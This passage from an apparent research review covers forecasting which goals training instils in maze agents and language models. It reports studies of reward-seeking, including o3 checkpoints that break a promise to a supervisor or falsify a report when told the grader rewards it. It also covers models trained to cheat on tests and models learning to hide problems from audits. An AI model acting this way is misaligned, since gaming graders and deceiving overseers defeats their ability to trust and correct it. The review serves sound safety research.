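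An agent is much more likely to show some rare behaviour than any particular one. The researchers list nine unusual agents among the 512, excluding one whose oddity they attribute to chance. At that rate, 100 runs would include at least one unusual agent about 83% of the time. The count depends on how they define unusual, and they searched 22 measurements per agent to find these cases. Still, a forecaster who assigns all the probability to the goals seen in a pilot study is probably leaving out a few per cent.

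A diverse set could be useful here even if it doesn't show how likely each goal is. A penalty that steers models away from the common goals might reach a goal that appears in 1 of 500 standard runs within a few dozen runs instead of 1,500. The forecaster would then know that the goal is possible, but would still need the standard runs to find out that it is rare.

A developer who can afford many runs could instead test each one and keep an agent that behaves as intended. This works only if behaviour on the test carries over to other inputs, and research on image classifiers gives a reason for caution. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), which does not study goals, measured how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one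 test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

### When does the seed matter?

In the collages, every standard run relied on the digit, and in the card-sorting experiments the order of cues was mostly stable across seeds. Why did seeds matter so much more in the maze?

One explanation is the size of the gap between candidates. Suppose cue A is easier to learn than cue B by an average amount $d$, and the random choices in a run add variation to this lead with a standard deviation of $s$. If the variation follows a bell curve, A wins with probability

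$$P(A) = \Phi(d/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no gap, each cue wins half the time, while a lead of two standard deviations gives A about 98% of the runs. On this simple model, 160 collage runs without an exception imply that the digit's lead was at least about two standard deviations. The red and green channels show a yellow line on a black background equally well, so the gap between them should be close to zero.

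The other explanation is that reinforcement learning increases $s$. An agent's early behaviour determines which situations it learns from next, so a small random difference at the start can grow. Classifiers lack this feedback because they see the same examples whatever they have learned.

The maze results favour the first explanation. When the researchers replaced textured backgrounds with black ones but kept the same learning algorithm, agents' choices between the gem and a red line became much more like their choices between the gem and a green line. The textures are unevenly spread over the colour channels, so they probably made one channel more useful than the other. Different seeds can also lead to different behaviour without reinforcement learning, as they did in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs with attention.

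But none of this measures how much reinforcement learning adds. Studies of success rates give mixed results. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with the same environment, architecture and training rule succeeded in about 26% to 67% of test episodes, depending on the seed. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs that started from the same fine-tuned language model succeeded on 46.8% to 48.8% of tasks of the kind used in training. A shared starting point may remove much of the variation, as it did when Teney and colleagues froze the early layers of a tissue classifier. However, two agents with equal success rates could still have different goals.

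Researchers could test this more directly by training classifiers to locate the yellow line in the same maze pictures and checking whether the classifiers split between red and green as evenly as the agents did. They could also dim the green part of the line in steps, which would widen the gap without changing the learning algorithm.

### Shape wins in another maze

A more recent maze study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), found instead that shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and blue diamonds, some of them in two stages with a different object in each, and then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects. Red, green and blue each occupied a single channel in this maze, so it avoided the ambiguity of yellow.

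They also built a model that predicts these choices from the training history alone. It gives each colour and shape a value, adds the two values for each object, and simulates how training on one object changes the values of the others. The chance of choosing object A over object B then depends on the difference between their values. The fitted model includes a measure of how strongly each feature drives generalisation:

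| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Even here, "shape over colour" is too simple, because red and blue are both stronger than the diamond. The fitted model implies that an agent trained on red crosses will choose a blue cross over a red diamond about 82% of the time, but that an agent trained on red diamonds will choose a red cross over a blue diamond only about 55% of the time. If the gap between candidates determines how much seeds matter, different seeds should mostly agree in the first case and might well disagree in the second.

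Brown and Young can't test this, because they trained only one agent for each training history. If the model predicts an even split, every agent could be indifferent, or half could strongly prefer one object and half the other. They also can't tell how many of the model's errors come from differences between seeds. The model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred 79.0% of the time, or 87.7% on a version of the measure that includes the chance of reaching neither. Both figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but a related measure of error barely rose on training histories held out from the fit.

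In the study, goals learned in the first stage persisted after the second, and swapping the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably. But what an agent had trained on mattered much more to the model's accuracy than the order of the stages. Without the order, accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 87.1%, while without any information about the first stage, it fell to 77.3%.

### One agent with several goals

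Assigning a probability to each goal assumes that a run adopts only one of them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that violated this assumption. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the same agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

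Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. They then predicted its choice from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and from both the straight-line distance and the number of steps between the cheese and the square where the paths divide. This raised the accuracy to 82.4%, so the goal the agent pursued depended partly on the layout of the maze.

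In a statistical follow-up, Peli Grietzer argued that straight-line distances affected the agent's choices, even though walls make them a poor guide to the number of steps. Grietzer argued that this doesn't fit a simple account in which the agent has a fixed desire for each destination and prefers whichever takes fewer steps to reach. The evidence was strong for the distance between the cheese and the corner. It was weaker for the straight-line distance between the cheese and the dividing square, which did not improve predictions in a second batch of mazes.

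A list containing only "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" would again have been incomplete. Reaching the corner doesn't earn the full reward in training, since the cheese could be on any of 25 squares. A rule such as "head for the top right, but go to the cheese when it is close" fits the training reward and is closer to what the agent did. Mini and colleagues found mostly similar patterns in over a dozen other networks trained with different cheese regions, so this kind of mixture was not limited to one seed.

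Averages can hide whether each agent behaves inconsistently or different agents behave differently. If agents reach the cheese in 70% of mazes overall, each agent might reach it in 70% of mazes, or 70% of the agents might always reach it and the rest never do. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied how often the cheese was away from the corner in training. Standard training kept producing agents that favoured the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere. In another task, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, separating the cheese from the dish 1% of the time was enough.

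Their main results are averages over seeds, so they don't show whether runs split near these thresholds. Maps of where individual agents succeeded suggest that at least part of the change happened within agents. With more of the informative mazes in training, an agent reached the cheese from a larger share of its possible positions, rather than switching goals all at once.

### Forecasts that people recorded in advance

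Before publishing the results on the cheese agent, Alexander Turner, who led the project, described its training and invited readers to predict how it would behave. Four people did so in detail. They all expected the agent to go to the cheese in some layouts and head for the top right in others, depending on distance or the size of the maze. One expected straight-line distance to matter more than distance through the maze. Another correctly predicted, with 90% confidence, that cheese nearer the corner would attract the agent more. Three expected a fairly sharp switch between the two behaviors, but Grietzer's analysis found a gradual one.

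They did less well at predicting what kind of goal the agent had. Three of them put the probability that it had a single objective that it planned towards at 10%, 10% and 0.5%, but they put most of their remaining probability on "something else weirder" than either one objective or several context-dependent goals. Mini and colleagues later described the agent as having several context-dependent goals. The two who gave a figure for this put it at 40% and 20%.

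These forecasts suggest that people can sometimes predict a mixed goal by thinking about the training data, without a diverse set or a simplicity score. The test was easy in some respects, because one forecaster had already discussed the results with the team and the questionnaire asked about distances and about separate cheese and corner policies. The test also covered only one network, so it couldn't show whether the forecasters knew how often another seed would produce the same behaviour.

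## Evidence from language models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights, but a language model starts a new task with habits from pretraining, its long initial training on text. These habits make some interpretations of the task much easier to learn than others. Forecasters can also run the model before it trains on the new task to see which strategies it already uses. Running an untrained maze agent reveals little, because it moves more or less at random.

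### What pretraining makes easy

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 on tasks that two rules could explain. GPT-3 learned each task in context, meaning from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In one task, the prompt contained 16 reviews, with positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the rule could be sentiment or topic. The test used reviews on which the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews.

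GPT-3 was much more likely to classify text by sentiment than by topic. It was generally also more likely to use sentiment than the length of the review, the final punctuation mark or the presence of particular words. Checking for an exclamation mark takes far less computation than judging sentiment, so most ordinary measures of simplicity would have predicted the wrong rule. Extractability, which predicted the features GPT-2 used after fine-tuning, would probably have done better, because keeping track of sentiment often helps a model predict text.

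The preference also depended on the training after pretraining. On sentence-pair tasks, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to use the rule that the dataset's makers intended, so a forecast for one version would often have been wrong for the other.

Strong preferences were hard to override. When the researchers wanted the instruction-trained version to use the alternative feature, it initially did so on 30.5% of test examples, averaged over tasks. Adding prompt examples that fit only the alternative feature raised this to 51.6%, and adding an explanation after each example raised it to 64.3%. These are old models, and prompting influences a model much less than training does, so the result shows that strong prior preferences exist but not how well they survive training.

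In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took a relation that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then changed the model's weights by fine-tuning it on some of the places (Paris is "crab", Tokyo is "zebra") without mentioning continents, and asked it about places left out of the training, such as Munich.

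A model can fit this training data by using continents or by memorising every place separately. All eleven models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, got every training example right, but their accuracy on new places varied greatly between relations. Mehri and Schütze predicted this accuracy from each model before fine-tuning. They fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal activations and measured how accurately it identified the original answer, such as the continent. Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy correlated with later generalisation at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each model (roughly 76% to 85% of the variance). The correlation remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the places or other subjects were in pretraining text, and the size of the relation.

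The classifier also gave some information about mistakes. A fine-tuned model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Wrong answers implied in this way, such as "Asia" for Munich, were more often among the classifier's top choices than among the pretrained model's.

This measurement is useful for forecasting because it is made before training and predicts behaviour on new inputs. But it compares relations with each other without testing a case where two relations fit the same labels. Researchers could test the ranking by fine-tuning a model on European countries that drive on the right and African countries that drive on the left, then asking about Ireland, which is in Europe and drives on the left. If readability ranks candidates correctly, the model should follow whichever relation the classifier read more accurately before fine-tuning.

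### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning can also leave open how widely a new behaviour should apply. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. The training data fits both a narrow rule ("write insecure code") and a general one ("behave badly"). Standard fine-tuning often produces something closer to the general rule, though the model behaves badly on some questions more than others.

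In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) changed during training, looking for runs that reached a different solution. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate, which might move a model from one solution to another. According to the conference abstract, they tested 29 schedules, all on one model and one narrow domain. No schedule produced better behaviour outside that domain with a similar or lower training loss.

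The general solution therefore does not depend on one particular learning-rate schedule. But none of the schedules penalised bad behaviour outside the domain, so all 29 runs count as standard runs here. They show that standard runs mostly reach the same kind of solution. There could still be a narrow solution that fits equally well but that standard training rarely finds, just as the collages contained usable photographs that no standard run used.

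Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This worked with activations from both the pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions. Such a predictor could help forecast where bad behaviour will appear. It presumably has to learn the link between activations and scores from models that have already been fine-tuned, so it is less useful for a kind of training that nobody has tried.

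The outcome itself is also hard to measure, because text length can affect the measurement. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response lengths between the datasets. When the researchers matched the lengths and kept the content the same, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer evaluation prompts substantially shift measured misalignment in two sizes of Qwen-2.5. As with the colour channels in the maze, a cue that was not on the list of candidates affected the result. A forecast that names only "narrow" and "general" could therefore look right or wrong depending on how long the test prompts are.

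### Forecasts from the model that training starts with

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually works by sampling several attempts at a task and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. A strategy that never appears among the attempts can't be reinforced directly, so the starting model's tendencies should strongly affect the result. Reflection, an AI developer, made a numerical forecast based on this reasoning in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

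Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of attempts, and its average reward is $g$ standard deviations above that of the alternatives. Its reward is then $(1-\pi)g$ above the group average, and the alternatives are $\pi g$ below it. Training pushes each one up or down in proportion to its advantage and to how often it appears, so the behaviour moves up by an amount proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)g$ and the alternatives move down by the same amount. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour therefore change at the rate

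$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

The equation implies that rare behaviours spread slowly even when they earn more reward. A behaviour starting at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10% with the same advantage. A forecaster who looked only at which strategy earns the most reward could easily choose one that is still rare when training stops. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern in a simple model of training.

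Reflection estimated $\kappa\eta$ from a single completed run and measured $\pi$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups of attempts before reinforcement learning began. Across 318 runs, a version of the equation for the reward predicted how much each part of the reward rose, with a correlation of 0.79. An alternative predictor, the score a model would get if it could keep the best of several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviours also correctly predicted whether certain misbehaviours would spread or die out under different reward functions, and Reflection used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting.

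This is the largest test of a forecast from the starting point, and it suggests that developers can predict quite a lot before an expensive run. However, the 0.79 figure is for increases in reward. Goals are also harder to measure than formatting habits, which are easy to count.

In the equation, $g = 0$ for candidates that earn the same reward, so their log-odds don't change and each keeps the share it had at the start. The best forecast would then be the starting model's mixture of goals, and it wouldn't require a simplicity score or an order of discovery.

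One problem with using it this way is that measuring $\pi$ requires counting how often the starting model pursues each goal, but goals that earn the same reward often lead to the same actions in training. Researchers would need inputs on which those goals lead to different actions.

The equation also treats each behaviour separately, whereas learning in one situation changes what a model does in others. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The agents in its games could keep using a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining text showed the switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch when that was the better choice, and closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy, even though most rewarded games involved the key. When the switch was rare enough in that text, training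 strengthened the existing preference for the key.

The number of times an agent tried the hammer at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Improvement depended on whether the run as a whole learned to switch. A forecast from starting frequencies would have to account for learning that carries over between decisions and for differences between seeds, since one run in ten never learned to switch.

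Sampling the starting model also produces a list of candidates. How often each strategy appears in this sample is more useful than how often it appears in a diverse set, because it reflects the proportions from which training starts. But the sample can miss rare strategies, and a missed strategy with a large enough advantage might still dominate by the end of a long run.

### Separating motives that look the same

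The hardest candidate goals to tell apart are doing what users or developers want and doing whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Both goals lead to the same actions as long as the grader rewards what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believes about the grader.

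The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy uses many more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

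The documents describe two opposing preferences because an earlier version with only one was misleading. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree, and started using comprehensions. Opposing preferences rule out this kind of inference. Højmark and colleagues put the information into the model's training rather than the prompt because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

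The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, except that the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already leaned towards the grader, and to weak training of that version. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a change between two checkpoints is better evidence than one model's score.

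In their main experiment, Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained 36 models from each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Preferences changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on tasks that mixed coding with a moral dilemma.

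The researchers also tested a conflict with higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
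| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

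These results answer part of the question about ranking. Højmark and colleagues named the candidate motives in advance and expected reinforcement learning to favour the motive of satisfying the grader, because working out what the grader will score highly earns reward under almost any reward function. They were right about the direction, and they found a way to create inputs that distinguish two motives ordinary tests can't separate. But they measured each checkpoint only after training had produced it, and the early checkpoint's 16-point difference on the promise task gave little indication of the later 78-point difference. All four checkpoints also came from one run, so they don't show how much the results would differ with another seed.

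The list of motives may also be incomplete. A model that cares about finishing the task, regardless of who is watching, would break the promise under either set of documents. The late checkpoint responded strongly to the documents, so this cannot be its only motive, but it could be one of several. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the kind of task. This fits the cheese-seeking agent's mixed goals better than a single label would.

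*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) later applied the method to a different model, Olmo 3, and did not reproduce the result. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models' training runs differ in many ways, and the failed replication doesn't show which differences matter. Still, forecasters shouldn't assume that reinforcement learning will noticeably increase reward-seeking in every model.

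Training that rewards cheating seems to have a larger effect. On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred list style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. The two cheating versions differed so much that knowing training rewards cheating would not have been enough to predict how strongly a model would follow its grader.

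### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Reflection's equation implies that if two motives earn exactly the same reward, neither should grow relative to the other. Yet reward-seeking grew during o3's training. One explanation is that the rewards weren't equal, because graders make mistakes and a model that attends to the grader can exploit them to earn more than a model that simply does the task.

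Another explanation is that reasoning about the grader is useful in every task, while most habits are useful in only a few. If a run has enough compute for 10,000 attempts and spreads them evenly over 10 tasks, a habit that works in one task can be reinforced in up to 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 tasks, that falls to 10. Reasoning about the grader can be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so adding tasks reduces only how often the narrower habits can be reinforced.

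In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. The starting probability therefore still matters, but a ranking based on it alone would be wrong when training has more variety than that.

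Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

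The toy model's prediction about variety is useful because developers choose how varied the training tasks are before a run. Comparing o3 with Olmo 3 can't test the prediction, since their training runs differed in much more than variety. A direct test would train copies of one starting model with the same compute on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, then use opposing beliefs about the grader to measure how far each copy follows the grader. Running several seeds at each level would also show whether more variety makes every run somewhat more reward-seeking or makes a larger share of runs strongly reward-seeking.

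## Forecasting a goal before deployment

A developer who already has the trained model can run it on inputs where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior and see what it does, so there is no need to forecast its goal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulated the deployment of finished models and got informative estimates of how often they would misbehave in real use, even when the simulation started from public chat datasets instead of private logs.

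A forecast is harder to make before the run, but the developer can still act on it by changing the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that repairing a model after each failed audit can overfit it to the audits, and may even teach it to hide the problem.

### What a list of candidates adds

Diversity-seeking training can find proxies that nobody had thought of, such as the few pixels of a digit that some models used in the collages. But each candidate is a network, and someone has to work out what it does. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing heat maps of the image regions each head relies on, by eye or automatically against existing outlines of the objects. This would show whether a head relies on a digit or a vehicle, but not whether it relies on the red or green channel in the yellow-line maze, because both channels cover the same pixels.

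Candidates can help to find distinguishing inputs even if nobody understands them. For each unlabelled input $x$, Lee and colleagues add up the differences between the heads' predictions,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$$

and pick the inputs with the highest totals. On the digit-and-vehicle pairs, labelling one such image was enough to identify the better head. In tasks where the proxy matched every training label, DivDis with 4 labelled images outperformed two other methods with 128. A forecaster can use the same inputs to test pilot runs and, later, the finished model. It makes sense to add some randomly chosen inputs, since a model that departs from every candidate where they all agree must be following a rule that isn't on the list.

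The disagreements also show which questions to ask a person. If eight candidates remain and four output yes on some input, the person's answer rules out half the list, so three well-chosen questions could leave only one. (ACE needed only one answer to choose between its two hypotheses.) These answers identify the goal the person wants, which may not be the goal that training produces. A forecaster who learns that the designer wants the coin knows which outcomes count as failures, but this is no reason to expect a standard CoinRun agent to pursue the coin.

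Finally, a diverse set can supply the rules that later measurements, such as description length, are meant to rank.

### Making and scoring the forecast

A forecast could proceed as follows:

1. Train a diverse set, and merge candidates that behave alike on the distinguishing inputs.
2. Keep a share of the probability for "none of these".
3. Score the remaining candidates, for example by weighing bits of description length against bits of fit, and convert the scores into probabilities.
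4. Train some small standard runs with different seeds, and adjust the probabilities.
5. Fix the forecast, then compare it with new standard runs.

Before the last step, the forecaster also needs a rule for deciding which candidate a run has adopted, such as requiring the run's behavior to agree with that candidate on at least 90% of the distinguishing inputs. Otherwise the forecaster could easily count a run that blends two goals as whichever goal makes the forecast look better.

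Suppose the forecast gives 0.7 to "reach the exit", 0.2 to "reach the coin" and 0.1 to "none of these". Of 20 new runs, 13 pursue the exit, 3 pursue the coin and 4 do something else. The log loss of a run is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to its outcome, so lower is better. The average is

$$-\frac{13\ln 0.7 + 3\ln 0.2 + 4\ln 0.1}{20} \approx 0.93$$

Giving the three outcomes equal probability would have produced a log loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ per run. The actual forecast assigned the combined results of all 20 runs about 27 times the probability that an equal split would have. If the forecaster had split all the probability between the exit and the coin, the loss would have been infinite, because four runs did something else.

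Equal shares are easy to beat, so the forecaster should also compare the forecast with one based on pilot runs alone, to test whether the list and its scores helped. Suppose that 8 of 10 pilots pursued the exit and 2 pursued the coin. Adding one imaginary run to each outcome, so that none has a probability of zero, gives probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, and an average loss of 0.97. The full forecast did better by about 0.04 per run. This makes the results only about twice as likely under the full forecast as under the pilot-only one, a difference that could easily be luck. At the same rate, it would take about 80 new runs to reach odds of 20 to 1. The imaginary run is also a crude guess, because ten pilots will usually miss a rare goal.

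Assigning each run to one goal works badly for agents with mixed goals. Brown and Young instead predicted how often each maze agent would reach one object, the other object or neither. They scored their predictions by KL divergence, which is the log loss minus the part no forecast could avoid. In the invented example, the best fixed forecast matches the observed shares of 0.65, 0.15 and 0.2 and has a log loss of 0.89. The KL divergence is therefore about 0.05 for the example's forecast and 0.21 for a forecast of equal shares.

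In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained in one stage, and it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, which made them easier to predict. For 89.7% of held-out pairs of objects, a single score per object for each agent was enough to predict which one the agent would choose more often.

### Forecasts of how training will generalise

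Chen and colleagues ran the largest test of such forecasts for language models. They used more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a failure such as sycophancy more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model. The test questions covered new datasets and the five most capable models, so forecasters had to extrapolate from weaker models.

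Their best method combines four measurements in a logistic regression:

- how often the failure arose in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure, as judged by a language model that reads samples of it
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind, from the same reading
- how often the target model already shows the failure

In 80.1% of comparisons between a case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, this method assigned the higher probability to the case with the increase. Leading language models that simply read the question and 100 training examples scored between 48% and 65%.

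The method's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four measurements, ranked cases almost as well as the regression but had a Brier score of 0.206, worse than the constant forecast. A forecaster can therefore rank cases well and still give poor probabilities, which is a reason to fit the conversion from scores to probabilities on earlier runs.

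This result is encouraging, but it is not yet a forecast of goals. The regression relies almost entirely on how strongly the dataset pushes a model towards misbehaviour in general, so it is probably better at predicting whether a dataset will cause misbehaviour than which of two motives a model will adopt. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions and studied only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

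Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to make forecasts without interpreting the content of the training data. The training examples appeared unrelated to the preferences they were meant to instil. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over these examples, then added a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answered test questions before fine-tuning. This took about a fifth of the computation of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

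| Intended favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the direction of change correctly for three of the four, but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. It got the direction wrong for New York, where fine-tuning on neutral data also cut the share, to 0.8%, so the forecast seems to have missed a general effect of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also report the best result from a range of multipliers, so a forecaster who had to choose a multiplier beforehand might do worse.

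*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology to reinforcement learning. The equation relates the change in a trait's average to how the trait varies with success. In a small simulated policy, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet traits that were more common in good actions spread and traits that were more common in bad actions declined. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread or decline. Forecasters could measure these correlations before training, but the correlations may change as the policy changes, so they probably predict the next few steps better than the end of a long run.

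### Limits of candidate lists

Methods such as DivDis need unlabelled inputs that resemble deployment, and a developer may not have any before deployment. Scimeca and colleagues instead produced them with an image generator trained on data in which the cues always matched, and found that it could still create new combinations of cues. They had to stop training the generator at the right time, because too little training led to poor images and too much led it to mostly reproduce the familiar combinations. Just 3,000 generated images made the models' predictions nearly as diverse as real images did, almost always within 5%.

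That is a good answer when deployment recombines familiar features, but such a generator is unlikely to produce a feature that never appears in training. Equal diversity also doesn't guarantee the same candidates. On the faces, generated images moved at most 23% of the models away from ethnicity, while real images moved up to 38%.

A shared representation can also restrict the list. In DivDis, all the heads use the same features, so a cue that those features omit can't become a candidate. Sharing features does keep training fast, with each step taking only about twice as long as a standard one. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining method. Picking one good network in advance would be hard, because none of those they tried was best on both of their main datasets, and accuracy on a standard image benchmark was an unreliable guide. Candidates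 from other architectures could lengthen the list, but the forecaster should still score them and run the pilots with the planned architecture.

Rewarding disagreement can also produce artificial rules. There are over a million ways to assign yes-or-no answers to 20 unlabelled inputs, and a flexible network can fit most of them alongside the training data. Lee and colleagues describe a model that reverses another's answer on every unlabelled input. The two disagree completely but rely on the same features, which is why DivDis rewards independence rather than disagreement.

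Atanov and colleagues' agreement score offers a further check, since a low score suggests that this kind of network does not easily learn the candidate rule. This check is safer than discarding rules because they look strange to a person, such as a rule that relies on a few pixels of a digit.

The small size of pilot runs may be the hardest limit to overcome, because the favoured goal can change with more data or longer training, as o3's checkpoints suggested. Results from weaker models can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues had language models make forecasts using a table of how weaker models had turned out after fine-tuning on the same data. These forecasts and a majority vote among the weaker models were both less accurate than the regression, which didn't use the weaker models' results. A forecaster trained to use pilot results might make better use of them.

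The best reply is to run pilots of several sizes and extrapolate the trend. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It found that the most important part of the change in a model's weights grows roughly linearly during reinforcement learning, and that extrapolating from a short early period kept over 96% of the reasoning performance of full training. But two models can reason equally well and pursue different goals. A direct test would extrapolate from the early checkpoints of a run like o3's, then check whether the extrapolated model follows the grader as closely as the real late checkpoint.

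### Changing the training instead

Developers could also work on changing what the model learns. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from an ordinary chat dataset. On multiple-choice tests, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment for all four models, though a simpler filter tied with it on one. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error.

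*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training that makes rare failures easier to forecast. In a game where the failure is leaking a password, the training improved five forecasting methods by factors of 153 to 632, although it had not used any of those methods. The larger pretrained model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies before this training and in none after it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also reduced the leaks to zero, so in this game a developer could have removed the failure directly.

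Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer the most developed alternative for reinforcement learning. They consider an environment with many levels, such as mazes with different layouts. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall more than $C$ short of the best return under the intended goal. Suppose that distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and that returns lie between 0 and 1.

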